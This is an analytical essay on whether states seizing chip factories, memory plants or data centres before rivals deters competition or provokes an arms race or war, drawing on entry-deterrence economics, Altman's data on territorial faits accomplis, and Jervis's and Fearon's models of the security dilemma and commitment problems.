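# Pre-emptive Seizure of Compute and Infrastructure: Does It Deter Rivals or Draw Them into a Race?

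## What counts as a pre-emptive seizure, and how a rival can respond

A pre-emptive seizure is taking control of a contested asset before a rival can take it or benefit from it. States have seized ports and islands this way, and some strategists now worry about the same happening to the factories and data centres that artificial intelligence depends on. Some of them think the first state to act shuts its rivals out, while others think the rivals respond with their own programmes, so that the seizure starts the race it was meant to prevent.

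A state could gain control of chip factories that its rival also needs without sending soldiers into them. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a scenario set in August 2027, after China has held live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months. Many shippers are staying away, and the market value of TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the dominant maker of advanced chips, has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. A Chinese state chip fund and the chipmaker SMIC then offer to buy 51% of TSMC. If TSMC and the government in Taipei agree, Beijing will protect the island's air and sea traffic. If they refuse, the exercises may continue for weeks or months. Collins and Erickson think such a bid is improbable and quite likely to fail if Beijing tried it. But American firms such as Apple and Nvidia depend on the same factories, so Washington would have to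 decide how to respond.

In this scenario, the United States is China's rival and also a third party, meaning a state that neither seizes the asset nor loses it.

### Seizing, destroying, cutting off, buying

Seizing an asset to use it strengthens the taker and weakens the rival. It is easily confused with three other acts, which give a rival different reasons to respond.

Destroying a rival's data centres reduces its computing power without adding to the attacker's. Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, this was the first use of physical force against the public cloud. Iran gained no computing power, and its enemies probably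 lost less than three damaged buildings suggest, since Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centres outside the war zone. Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026) reported that the Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they wanted to identify how the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI's analysts thought it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites held military work, and read the strikes mostly as a message. NDTV's *Why Iran's drone strikes on data centres signal a new war frontier* also mentions a reported American or Israeli strike on a data centre in Tehran the same month.

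Cutting off supply withholds what an asset produces or needs, but leaves the asset intact and under the same owner. Governments usually do this through export controls, which forbid sales to foreign buyers or require a licence for them. One example is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts Samsung's shipments to Chinese customers at about 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. New American controls then effectively closed the Chinese market, while the Korean factories kept the same owners. By the second half of 2025, four American chip designers were taking nearly all of the world's supply. A government can reverse a cut-off by issuing licences, so a cut-off leaves more room for a deal than destruction does. Cutting off supply and destroying an asset are both forms of denial, which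 means keeping an asset from a rival without necessarily using it oneself.

Buying an asset gives the same control as seizing it, but the seller consents, and governments can stop the sale by much milder means. When Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-backed chip firm, bid for stakes in three Taiwanese testing and packaging companies in 2015, Taipei put the bids through a security review and ended all three, as Collins and Erickson recount. Their 2027 scenario is harder to classify because TSMC shares are sold under a contract at a set price, but with a navy offshore. A workable test is whether the seller could refuse and be no worse off than before the pressure began. TSMC could not, so the deal counts as a seizure. Collins and Erickson propose that American authorities treat it as one and invalidate the coerced share sales, which would matter because investors based in the United States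 hold 41% of the company's Taiwan-listed shares. Governments can also take control of a firm on their own soil by legal order, as the Dutch government did in 2025 with the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia.

### Pre-emptive and preventive action

Scholars of war use "pre-emptive" more narrowly, to mean striking first because an enemy attack is imminent or already under way. They call an attack "preventive" when no enemy attack is imminent and the aim is to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The political scientist Levy makes this distinction in a 2011 article, where he treats preventive war as one of many strategies that rest on "better-now-than-later" logic. He links it to the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its neighbour may prefer to fight while the odds are still good.

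Many pre-emptive seizures therefore have a preventive motive. A state that occupies a port because the enemy's fleet has already sailed for it is pre-empting in both senses. A state that takes a chip factory because its rival's AI industry might overtake its own in five years is acting before the rival can benefit, but it faces no imminent attack. Onlookers are likely to judge the two differently. Disrupting an attack that is already coming is fairly uncontroversial, but a preventive move is a choice, and other states may reasonably wonder whether they will be next.

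### What there is to take in the AI supply chain

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it comes chiefly from specialised chips in data centres. Its supply chain crosses several countries, and only a few firms matter at most of its stages.

The split between chip design and manufacturing dates to the 1980s, when "fabless" companies began designing chips and leaving production to foundries, according to Toews's *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI* (2023). Nvidia is fabless, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that its chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute. TSMC is a foundry. Its fabs (chip factories) make almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's, mostly in Taiwan, though an American expansion began operating in 2025. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in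 the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. These shares include phone chips and many other products, so they understate how much AI depends on TSMC.

TSMC has substitutes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had new "2-nanometre" devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. But it also describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity, and factories that are already full would be limited substitutes in the year after a seizure.

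Fabs in turn depend on their suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest patterns onto silicon. The specialised chemicals come largely from Japan, and the design software from the United States and Britain.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the chip's high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then packages the chip, mounting memory and processor side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. According to Epoch AI's data, packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory did, and the memory shortage looks set to last through 2027. Processor wafers were less of a constraint, because the four big American designers used only about 11% of the leading-edge supply in 2024 and 2025 and could outbid phone makers for more. A state planning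 a seizure in 2024 would therefore have wanted the packaging plants, but by 2026 it might get more leverage from memory.

The finished chips go into data centres. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though it cautions that such counts don't account for size. Epoch AI put the American share of AI chip cluster performance at about three-quarters in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%. It also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, including in the Emirates.

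An army can occupy any of these sites, but it would not get the same thing from each.

| Link | What a captor would hold | What it would still need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Offices and files; the engineers may leave | Foundries to make the chips |
| Machines and chemicals | One stage only, since the makers sit in several countries | The rest of the chain |
| Fabs | Buildings, machines, half-finished wafers | Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, foreign designs, willing staff |
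| Memory plants | Buildings and machines | New machines, and processors to attach the memory to |
| Packaging plants | Buildings and machines | Processors and memory |
| Data centres | Working chips | Electricity now, replacement chips later |

Toews expects foreign suppliers to refuse to work with an invader, so even an undamaged fab would stop making advanced chips. Collins and Erickson are less sure, because suppliers that follow American restrictions today might stop if the United States proved unwilling to keep the sea lanes open. Whether the seizer could use the fab therefore depends on the political decisions of third parties as well as on engineering.

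A captured data centre has the opposite problem. Its chips could run without any new deliveries, but they lose ground quickly. Stanford HAI puts the growth of world AI compute at 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, a captured stock equal to 10% of the world total falls to about 3% of it after one year and below 1% after two. (If TSMC's fabs stopped, the growth would slow sharply too, and the captured chips would hold their value for much longer.)

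### How a rival can answer

A rival has roughly six responses open to it, and it can combine them.

- Accept the loss. Collins and Erickson find it very plausible that American allies, and powerful interests inside the United States, would refuse to cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC, because the cost to their own economies would be dire. Beijing could encourage this by continuing to sell them chips.
- Bargain. Whoever holds the fab needs machines and chemicals, and the rival needs chips, so both have something to trade.
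- Retaliate elsewhere, with sanctions or an embargo. If the embargo covers the captured fab's own software and materials, retaliation becomes denial.
- Seize something similar, such as another factory or another port, before the first seizer reaches that as well.
- Build its own. This is slow and may never catch up. GlobalFoundries had Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth behind it and still gave up on leading-edge chips in 2018, as Toews recounts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI calculates, it would reach only about 11%.
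- Attack, either to recover the asset or to wreck it. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait after a build-up of about six months. Collins and Erickson doubt that China, with nuclear weapons and the lessons of that war, would allow the same.

Race entry means that a rival starts, or greatly expands, its own effort to obtain the same kind of asset or capability, whether by building it or by seizing something similar. Sanctions and air strikes do not count. The effort does not have to succeed, so a state that spends heavily on fabs and stays far behind has still entered the race.

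Strategic stability is a condition in which no side sees an advantage in striking first or in a sudden bid for dominance. A seizure can damage it without setting off a race. If the seizure leaves the rival with no hope of building a substitute, the rival may decide that its position will only get worse and attack while it still can. Conversely, a rival that spends ten years building its own fabs has entered the race, but it no longer needs the contested factory and has less reason to fight over it.

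### Five questions for every case

1. What did the state take? A factory that keeps producing, a finite stock and a well-placed harbour give rivals different things to worry about.
2. Could it use what it took, and for how long without outside help?
3. Did the rival have substitutes, and did they have capacity to spare?
4. What did third parties do, and how soon?
5. Had they planned to do it anyway?

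Prior plans are the hardest thing to establish, because this requires a comparison with events that never happened. In the 2027 scenario, if the United States opens a string of new fabs in the years after China gains control of TSMC, it could appear to be entering a race even if some of those fabs were already planned. TSMC announced a $40 billion investment in two Arizona fabs in late 2022, in response to what Toews describes as heavy American pressure and lavish subsidies. If the United States had been on course for four new fabs and ended up with six, the seizure would explain only two of them, and attributing all six to it would overstate its effect threefold.

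Better archives would only partly solve this. States tend to seize what their rivals already want, so rivals would enter a race after many seizures even if seizing had no effect. The bias can also run the other way. A cautious government may seize only where it expects no response, and then the lack of one is poor evidence of deterrence. Rivals can also respond before a seizure happens. The US government backed the Arizona fabs partly to reduce its reliance on factories in East Asia, so some of its response to losing Taiwan's factories would predate the loss, and a simple before-and-after comparison would miss it. Officials' explanations are also unreliable, because a government that already wanted a programme has reason to blame a neighbour's aggression for it.

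The most useful evidence of whether a seizure changed a rival's plans is dated paperwork from before it, such as budgets, site purchases and equipment orders, together with any later revisions. Where no records survive, a similar state that faced no seizure can serve as a rough comparison. A response within weeks often means that the plan already existed, even if it looks like a reaction, because nobody designs a fab or plans an occupation from nothing in that time.

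## The view that seizing first keeps rivals out

People who favour seizing first expect a rival to give up once the asset is taken, because continuing to compete would no longer be worthwhile. Economists developed this argument for firms in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and it is easiest to follow in that setting because it requires only simple arithmetic. Scholars of war reached a similar conclusion about states by considering which side would have to start the fighting.

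### Capacity that cannot be undone

An established firm wants newcomers to believe that they will lose money if they enter its market. It can threaten a price war, but the threat is weak because a price war would hurt both firms once a newcomer had entered. In 1977 the economist Michael Spence suggested that the firm could make a stronger threat by building more plant than it needs and leaving some of it idle, ready to flood the market if anyone enters. The firm cannot get back the money it spent on the plant, so it cannot quietly abandon the plan.

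Avinash Dixit found a gap in Spence's argument, which relied on a threat that the firm would not want to carry out when the time came. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, describes Spence's equilibrium as not "subgame-perfect" for this reason. Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) keeps the idea that a firm's early decisions shape what a newcomer expects, but argues that only capacity the firm would use can deter entry. Building early still helps because it lowers the cost of producing more. If a unit of capacity costs *r* and running it costs *w*, a firm that has yet to build pays *w + r* for each extra unit of output. A firm that has already built pays only *w*, so it will produce more, and the newcomer knows this.

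Suppose the market price is 100 minus total output, capacity costs 30 a unit, running it costs 10 a unit, and a newcomer must spend 150 to enter. If neither firm has built anything, each will produce 20 units at a price of 60, and the newcomer will make a profit of 250. If the established firm has already built capacity for 40 units, it will use all of it whether or not the newcomer enters. The newcomer's best option would then be to sell 10 units at a price of 50, which would lose it 50 overall, so it stays out. The established firm earns 800, which is 100 less than the 900 it would have earned with no threat of entry, but twice the 400 it would have earned by sharing the market.

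Later work partly revived the idea that idle capacity deters entry. *Barriers to Entry and Competitive Strategies* (1981) tested five industries and found that idle capacity appeared to deter entry strongly. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, Deneckere and Faith (2000) modeled firms that commit to capacity one after the other and then compete on price. In their model, the established firm may leave some capacity idle.

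But building more capacity does not always make a firm safer. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* adds fixed costs that a firm can avoid by closing down. A newcomer can then enter with so much capacity that the established firm does better to leave. To prevent this, the established firm usually has to hold less capacity than it otherwise would. This matters for occupations because a state can stop paying for a garrison by withdrawing it. A rival might not need to retake a captured factory by force if it can make the occupation too expensive to continue.

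### Buying what a rival needs

A firm can also keep a competitor out by buying something the competitor cannot do without. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982, but the same calculation applies to a mine or a chip factory.

Suppose a monopoly earns 100 and two competitors would earn 40 each. A newcomer that gets the input goes from earning nothing to earning 40, so it will pay up to 40. The incumbent earns 100 if it wins the input and 40 if it loses, so it will pay up to 60. It bids 41 and wins, which leaves it 19 better off than if it had lost, even if it never uses the input. The incumbent can outbid the newcomer because 100 is more than 40 plus 40. Two rivals together usually earn less than one monopoly because competition lowers prices.

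If there are two substitute routes into the market, the newcomer needs only one of them and will pay up to 40 for whichever is left. To keep the newcomer out, the incumbent has to win both, which costs more than 80 to protect something worth 60, so it does better to let the newcomer in.

A state working out how rivals could get chips without a particular factory should therefore ask which parts of the supply chain can replace each other and which are needed together. Intel's and Samsung's factories are partial substitutes for TSMC's, so the state would have to consider all three companies. A chip needs lithography machines, memory and packaging, so a state could block a rival by controlling any one of them, provided that nobody else can supply it.

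Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument holds only if patents cannot be resold. If they can, the firm that develops the technology most efficiently always wins the race, and pre-emptive patenting never happens. An inefficient incumbent gains more by letting the more efficient firm develop the technology and trading with it afterwards. The equivalent for states is one that keeps selling chips to its rival after the seizure. The seizure then changes who collects the money and who could stop the sales, but it does not yet exclude anyone.

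Jennifer Reinganum questioned another of Gilbert and Newbery's assumptions, that the highest spender is certain to get the patent. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) treats discovery as partly luck, so spending more only makes an early success more likely. In this model the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning its old profits until the discovery, while the challenger earns nothing until it succeeds.

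Gilbert and Newbery's result fits an asset that already exists, has no substitute and goes to whoever pays most for it. Reinganum's result fits a discovery not yet made, especially one that would make the incumbent's present business obsolete. A race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, involves both. The chip factories already exist, and a state could try to seize them next month. But the AGI it hopes to build with their chips is still uncertain, and a rival with fewer chips may build it first by a better method.

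### Leaving the rival to start the fight

States usually have no auction to win, but a state can still gain an advantage by moving first. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which holds a party responsible for an accident if it could still have prevented it after the other party no longer could. He argues that when both sides want to avoid a confrontation, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges things as it likes and leaves the other to stop or turn aside.

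One of his examples is Quemoy, an island that Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. Chiang moved a large share of his best troops there. They could hardly have evacuated under fire, so if China attacked, they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them. This meant China could avoid a war only by not attacking.

A seizure can likewise shift the burden of making the dangerous move from the seizer to the rival. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on this reversal: "The former defender is now the potential challenger."

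Schelling also gives a reason to expect less resistance when the asset is outside the rival's territory. Everyone assumes that a state will defend its homeland, but the state has to convince others that it would fight for a distant place. In his account, Western governments left Hungary to the Soviet Union in 1956 because Hungary did not seem worth the risk of a Soviet military reaction, whichever side would have suffered more. By this logic, the United States would find it harder to convince a rival that it would fight over a factory in Taiwan than over a data centre in Virginia.

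A fait accompli is a limited gain that a state takes without consent, expecting the loser not to fight to reverse it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares it to robbery. An armed robber can shoot a man and take his wallet, which is brute force, or demand the wallet at gunpoint, which is coercion. He can also grab the wallet and bet that the owner will not attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli.

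A state could negotiate for a share of an asset instead of seizing it. The political scientist Ahmer Tarar built a formal model to explain why it might not, and a War on the Rocks article on such tactics describes his answer as a commitment problem. A state that already holds an asset relies less on others' promises than one that has negotiated a share of it.

How much a state can safely take depends on what the loser would gain by fighting. Suppose the loser has an even chance of recovering the asset through a war that would do it 20 units of damage. It will fight for anything worth more than 40 units and accept smaller losses, so a careful seizer takes something worth slightly less than 40. But the seizer has to guess both the odds and the damage, and the loser has a strong incentive to exaggerate its willingness to fight.

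By the same reasoning, a state should occupy an empty place before a rival does. Altman calls it a serious vulnerability that Japan has no troops on the Senkakus, uninhabited islands that Japan controls and China claims. Even a small garrison would act as a tripwire, because China could not take the islands without attacking Japanese soldiers. Altman adds that sending the garrison would itself be risky, and that Japan is gradually losing its chance to do so as China grows stronger.

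### How often a grab leads to war

Altman's main evidence is a list of land grabs since 1918. He sorts the cases by what the challenger wanted. Attempts to conquer a whole state count as brute force, transfers of territory under threat as coercion, and attempts to take a small part of a state as faits accomplis. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that states seized territory in 112 such grabs between 1918 and 2016. PoliSciData's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, a summary of Altman's 2017 article, reports that coercive threats produced only 13 transfers over the same years.

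States seized more than eight pieces of land for every one they obtained by threats. The figures leave out failed attempts, so they don't show that seizing land succeeds more often than threatening to. If states rarely demand territory, 13 gains by threat could even be a good record. Some governments may also give way before anyone makes an open threat, and such cases are easy to miss.

Altman's figures for islands strongly favour the seizer. He counts 36 island grabs since 1918, 28 of them distinct, and only the Argentine seizure of the Falklands led to war. In none of them did a third party fire a shot to defend the victim. His wider figures are less favourable. His 112 land grabs make up 84 distinct cases, as The National Interest reports, and 28 of these, or one in three, met immediate retaliation.

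Dan Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. It shows that miscalculated faits accomplis sparked many of the wars since 1945, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, where he was once a postdoctoral researcher. This is compatible with the calm record on islands, because most grabs can pass without a war even if many wars begin with a grab that went wrong.

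States also changed how they take land, as *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) describes. Before 1945, they often started a war and then occupied large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war, increasingly choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) uses the term "gray areas" for islands awkwardly placed between two countries and stretches of unclear border. About two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 were in these areas.

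Part of the low rate of war must therefore come from the choice of target, and a leading chip factory is a very different target. It stands in a crowded and defended place, everyone knows whose it is, and large parts of the world economy depend on it. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material value of land largely fails to explain the seizures since 1945. In their view, states more often take territory to be seen taking it, and the seizures often stem from the career incentives of military officers. If so, the typical case in the data is a poor guide to how a rival would respond to losing something it badly needs.

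Scale is also a problem, because to control TSMC's main factories by force, China would have to conquer Taiwan, which would be brute force in Altman's scheme. In *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy* (2020), the military analyst Michael Kofman regards large-scale conquest as easier to deter than a true fait accompli. A share purchase under naval pressure, as in Collins and Erickson's scenario, is closer to a fait accompli.

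The counts also record wars and changes of control, but not whether the loser began a programme of its own. If a state accepts the loss of an island and then doubles its navy, the seizure still looks like a success in this data. Altman himself suggests that if China took only the largest of the Senkakus, Japan might occupy the smaller ones, which would mean joining a race without fighting.

### A lead in compute that lasts

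Part of the argument for moving first in AI is that a state with a large enough lead in compute might keep it for good. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made this case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. Unless China could get that many, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He thought this lead might last, because AI systems can eventually help to build better ones.

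Amodei was arguing for export controls and did not propose seizing anything, but a government that accepted his reasoning about the lead would also have a motive to seize chip factories. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still opposed selling China chips, chipmaking machines or data centres, arguing that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips and that those years were probably the critical ones.

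Because compute is growing quickly, a large lead in quantity can be a fairly short lead in time. According to Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, the United States had about five times China's share of AI cluster performance. If both countries' compute grew at the worldwide rate of 3.3 times a year, China would reach any given American level about 16 months later. A seizure that doubled the American advantage to ten times would add only about seven months.

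Stopping the rival's growth has a much larger effect. If China's compute stopped growing while America's kept growing at the same pace, the fivefold advantage would become more than sixteenfold after one year and more than fiftyfold after two. The argument therefore applies better to factories, which supply new chips, than to data centres.

Even so, the lead becomes permanent only if the leader can use the delay to pull further ahead or to stop the follower. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that economists' answers depend heavily on whether past research carries over. In several earlier models, a firm's past research does not improve its present chance of a discovery, so nobody can pull ahead and pre-emption is impossible. Where progress is certain, as Gilbert and Newbery assume, even a tiny advantage lets the leader keep its rival out while still behaving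 like a monopolist.

AI development seems to lie somewhere between these extremes. Chips and trained models carry over from one year to the next, but a follower can read published methods, hire the leader's staff or steal a finished model. AI that speeds up AI research would make past work a bigger advantage, as long as the developer keeps the gains to itself.

### Where states differ from firms

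A firm that outbids its competitor still owns what it bought the following year, because a court will evict anyone who moves in. No court does this for a state that has seized a factory. In the worked example, buying the input for 41 left the incumbent 19 better off. If the loser can take the input back by force, the incumbent may have spent its 41 for nothing. Once the chance of that rises above about 32%, the purchase is a bad one, even before counting the cost of the fighting. (A state that seizes an asset may pay its owner nothing, but it still has to pay soldiers, and probably lose some trade.)

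A rival state may also value entry more than a firm would. The firms in the example care only about their own earnings, while states care how they stand against each other. Suppose each side counts the gap between its own earnings and the other's. If the newcomer stays out, the incumbent is 100 ahead, and if it enters, they are level. Entry is then worth 100 to the newcomer, and preventing it is worth 100 to the incumbent. Both will pay up to that amount, so the incumbent can no longer expect the newcomer to drop out first. A rival that believes the prize is a permanent lead therefore has strong reason to keep bidding.

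Dixit's model has a related limit. University of Ferrara's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a set of lecture slides on his paper, lists among the model's assumptions that the rules of competition after entry are set from outside. The established firm can change its starting position but not those rules. A state that has lost a factory can bomb it, blockade it or persuade the machine makers to stop servicing it, and any of these would change what the capacity is worth to whoever seized it.

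Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, model conflict between states as a bargaining game in which each side can challenge the status quo. Seizing first keeps rivals out if challenges are strategic substitutes, meaning that a challenge by one side makes the other less inclined to challenge. If they are strategic complements, a challenge makes the other side more inclined to do so. Baliga and Sjöström find that challenges are complements when the losses from conflict are small and the first-mover advantage is large, and substitutes otherwise.

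A large first-mover advantage is the reason to seize compute, but if conflict would do little damage, that advantage also makes the rival more likely to act. The argument for seizing first therefore depends on conflict being very damaging. War between the United States and China, both nuclear powers, would be ruinous, which supports the view that the side that failed to seize first would hold back. But the danger of war restrains a rival only if it believes that its response could lead to one, and stopping the sale of spare parts or building a factory at home probably would not.

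## The view that seizing first provokes rivals

People who think seizures provoke rivals expect a state that loses access to a chip factory to arm itself, enter the race or attack, and they give three reasons. A state's efforts to protect itself can frighten others into doing the same. A state that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. Governments outside the dispute may decide to acquire similar assets while they can. Fear and imitation mainly lead states to enter the race, while expected decline leads them to attack, so evidence for one reason isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

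### Why one state's safety alarms another

Political scientists call the spread of fear between states the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a strong navy before the First World War, Britain thought it could only be meant for attack, and often overlooked how exposed Germany's colonies and trade had been.

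Countries that aren't self-sufficient try to secure their wartime supplies by controlling resources abroad, which Jervis thinks partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. This motive would disappear if an international authority could guarantee access. A state might likewise seize a chip factory only because it fears being cut off. But if its rival bought chips from the same factory, the seizure exposes the rival to the same danger.

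A state that seizes first may not feel safe for long either. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years his generals found a new area they had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that these gateways kept getting further from India. Similarly, a state that held a fab would soon worry about the machines, chemicals and sea lanes it depends on.

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state's neighbours can tell its defensive preparations from offensive ones.

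| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Arms races are likely, and a crisis pushes both sides to strike first | States worry about each other, but can usually all be fairly safe |
| **Offence and defence look different** | Conquest is possible, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and others get some warning | States have little to fear |

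With compute, whether attack or defence has the advantage depends on whether the attacker wants to destroy it or capture it. An attacker who only wants to destroy it has the advantage, because data centres are large, fixed and easy to find, and Iran's strikes showed that drones can get through to them. Capturing a working fab in a defended country is much harder. Jervis adds that strong defences also help an attacker who has already taken ground, which is why Britain and France had great trouble pushing Germany out of France in the First World War. So the first state to seize an unguarded asset gains the defender's advantage, which gives every other state a reason to get there sooner.

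Compute does badly on Jervis's other test because the same chips can serve a bank or an army. Jervis notes that seizing a railway or a port alarms other states more if the asset has no commercial value, since the state can then only want it for military reasons. A chip factory has enormous commercial value, so a state could seize one without planning a war. But it can't prove this to its rivals, and a cautious rival will prepare for war.

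Governments' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the technology itself. In 1914 trenches and machine guns strongly favoured defence, but governments thought attack had the advantage and acted on that belief. Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI would favour attack or defence in a war, so governments could easily make the same mistake.

Fearon raises a good objection to Jervis's claim about attack in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He points out that technology favouring the attacker may simply make both total victory and total defeat more likely. States that care most about survival might then be less willing to fight. This weakens the link from offensive advantage to war more than the link to arms races, since a state that fears total defeat still has strong reason to arm.

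### When a state prefers war to the peace it expects

Fearon mainly asked why governments fight destructive wars when they could agree beforehand on roughly the division that a war would produce. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which a small model makes clearer.

Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The rising state proposes each division, and the declining state can accept or fight. The winner of a war this year gets both prizes. The declining state would win with probability *p* this year and *q* next year, and fighting in either year would reduce its payoff by *c*.

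If it fights now, it can expect 2*p* − *c*. If it waits, the rising state will offer it just enough next year to prevent a war, which is *q* − *c*. The most the rising state can add this year is the whole of the first prize, so waiting is worth at most 1 + *q* − *c*. The declining state therefore attacks now if

2*p* − *q* > 1.

The cost of war drops out because the declining state pays it either way, in the fighting or in a worse offer next year.

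If *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, fighting is worth 1.3 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 1.1, so it attacks even if the rising state offers it all of this year's prize. If *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4 instead, fighting is worth 1.1 and waiting up to 1.3, so the rising state can avoid war by giving up at least 0.8 of this year's prize. In the first case, promising more next year would also prevent war if the declining state could trust the promise, but by then the rising state would have no reason to keep it.

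Fearon thinks the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, though it may not expect anyone to invade it. His example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

A seizure matters in this model because it lowers *q*. Suppose the two states start with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, where a deal is possible, and the rising state then takes a fab that will strengthen it next year. If *q* falls to 0.1, then 2*p* − *q* rises to 1.1 and the rival attacks. But if the seizure also weakens the rival immediately, lowering *p* to 0.5, then 2*p* − *q* is only 0.9 and a deal is possible again. Captured data centres could lower *p* at once because their chips already work, whereas a fab that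 needs a year to produce useful chips gives the rival a year to act.

The model overstates the chances of peace because it ends after two years. If the prize comes every year for ten years, the condition for attacking now is 10*p* − 9*q* > 1. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, the left side is 2.4. A state that expects its losses to last will therefore fight over a much smaller decline.

The result also depends on who makes the offers. If the declining state makes them, it keeps whatever peace saves, so the destruction war would cause again affects its decision. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzes this case for patient states over many rounds. If war destroys a share *d* of everything at stake, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). The threshold is 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of what is at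 stake, and 33 points if it would destroy a quarter. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough. On these assumptions, fear of decline is a poor reason for a nuclear war, but it could be a good reason for a strike that both sides expect to stay small.

States can also fight over something because it would change their later bargaining power. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to demand more, and the two sides fought a war they had both wanted to avoid.

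But a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, shows that such disputes need not end in war if the states can divide the asset finely enough. The stronger side then takes a little at a time, and no single step is worth fighting over. War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in power, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Chip deliveries can be divided finely because they can go up or down every month, but control of the only leading-edge fab is much more like the pass, since losing it could shift a lot of power at once.

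This suggests that a state that seized a fab might avoid an attack by sending its rival some of the machinery or chips. In Fearon's model, a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation", in which a state that took territory was expected to let others gain some too, as an example of this. Promising to sell chips later would help much less, since the seizer could stop selling them whenever it liked.

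### What bystanders learn from a seizure

Seizing a factory is expensive and risky, so other governments may reasonably conclude that the seizer knows something they don't. Fearon argues more generally that a signal between states is informative only if a less determined state would not accept the expense or risk of sending it.

Suppose a bystander thinks there is a 20% chance that leading-edge compute will decide the balance of power. It assumes that the seizer knows whether compute is decisive, and that the seizer has a 50% chance of taking a fab if it is and a 5% chance if it isn't. After watching a seizure, the bystander should raise its estimate from 20% to about 71%. If it instead thinks the seizer had a 30% chance of taking the fab for other reasons even if compute isn't decisive, its estimate should rise only to about 29%.

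China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, so other governments could infer fairly little from an invasion about how China views chips, even though some strategists argue that the fabs themselves make an attack more likely. They could infer more from a bid for TSMC alone, like the one Collins and Erickson imagine.

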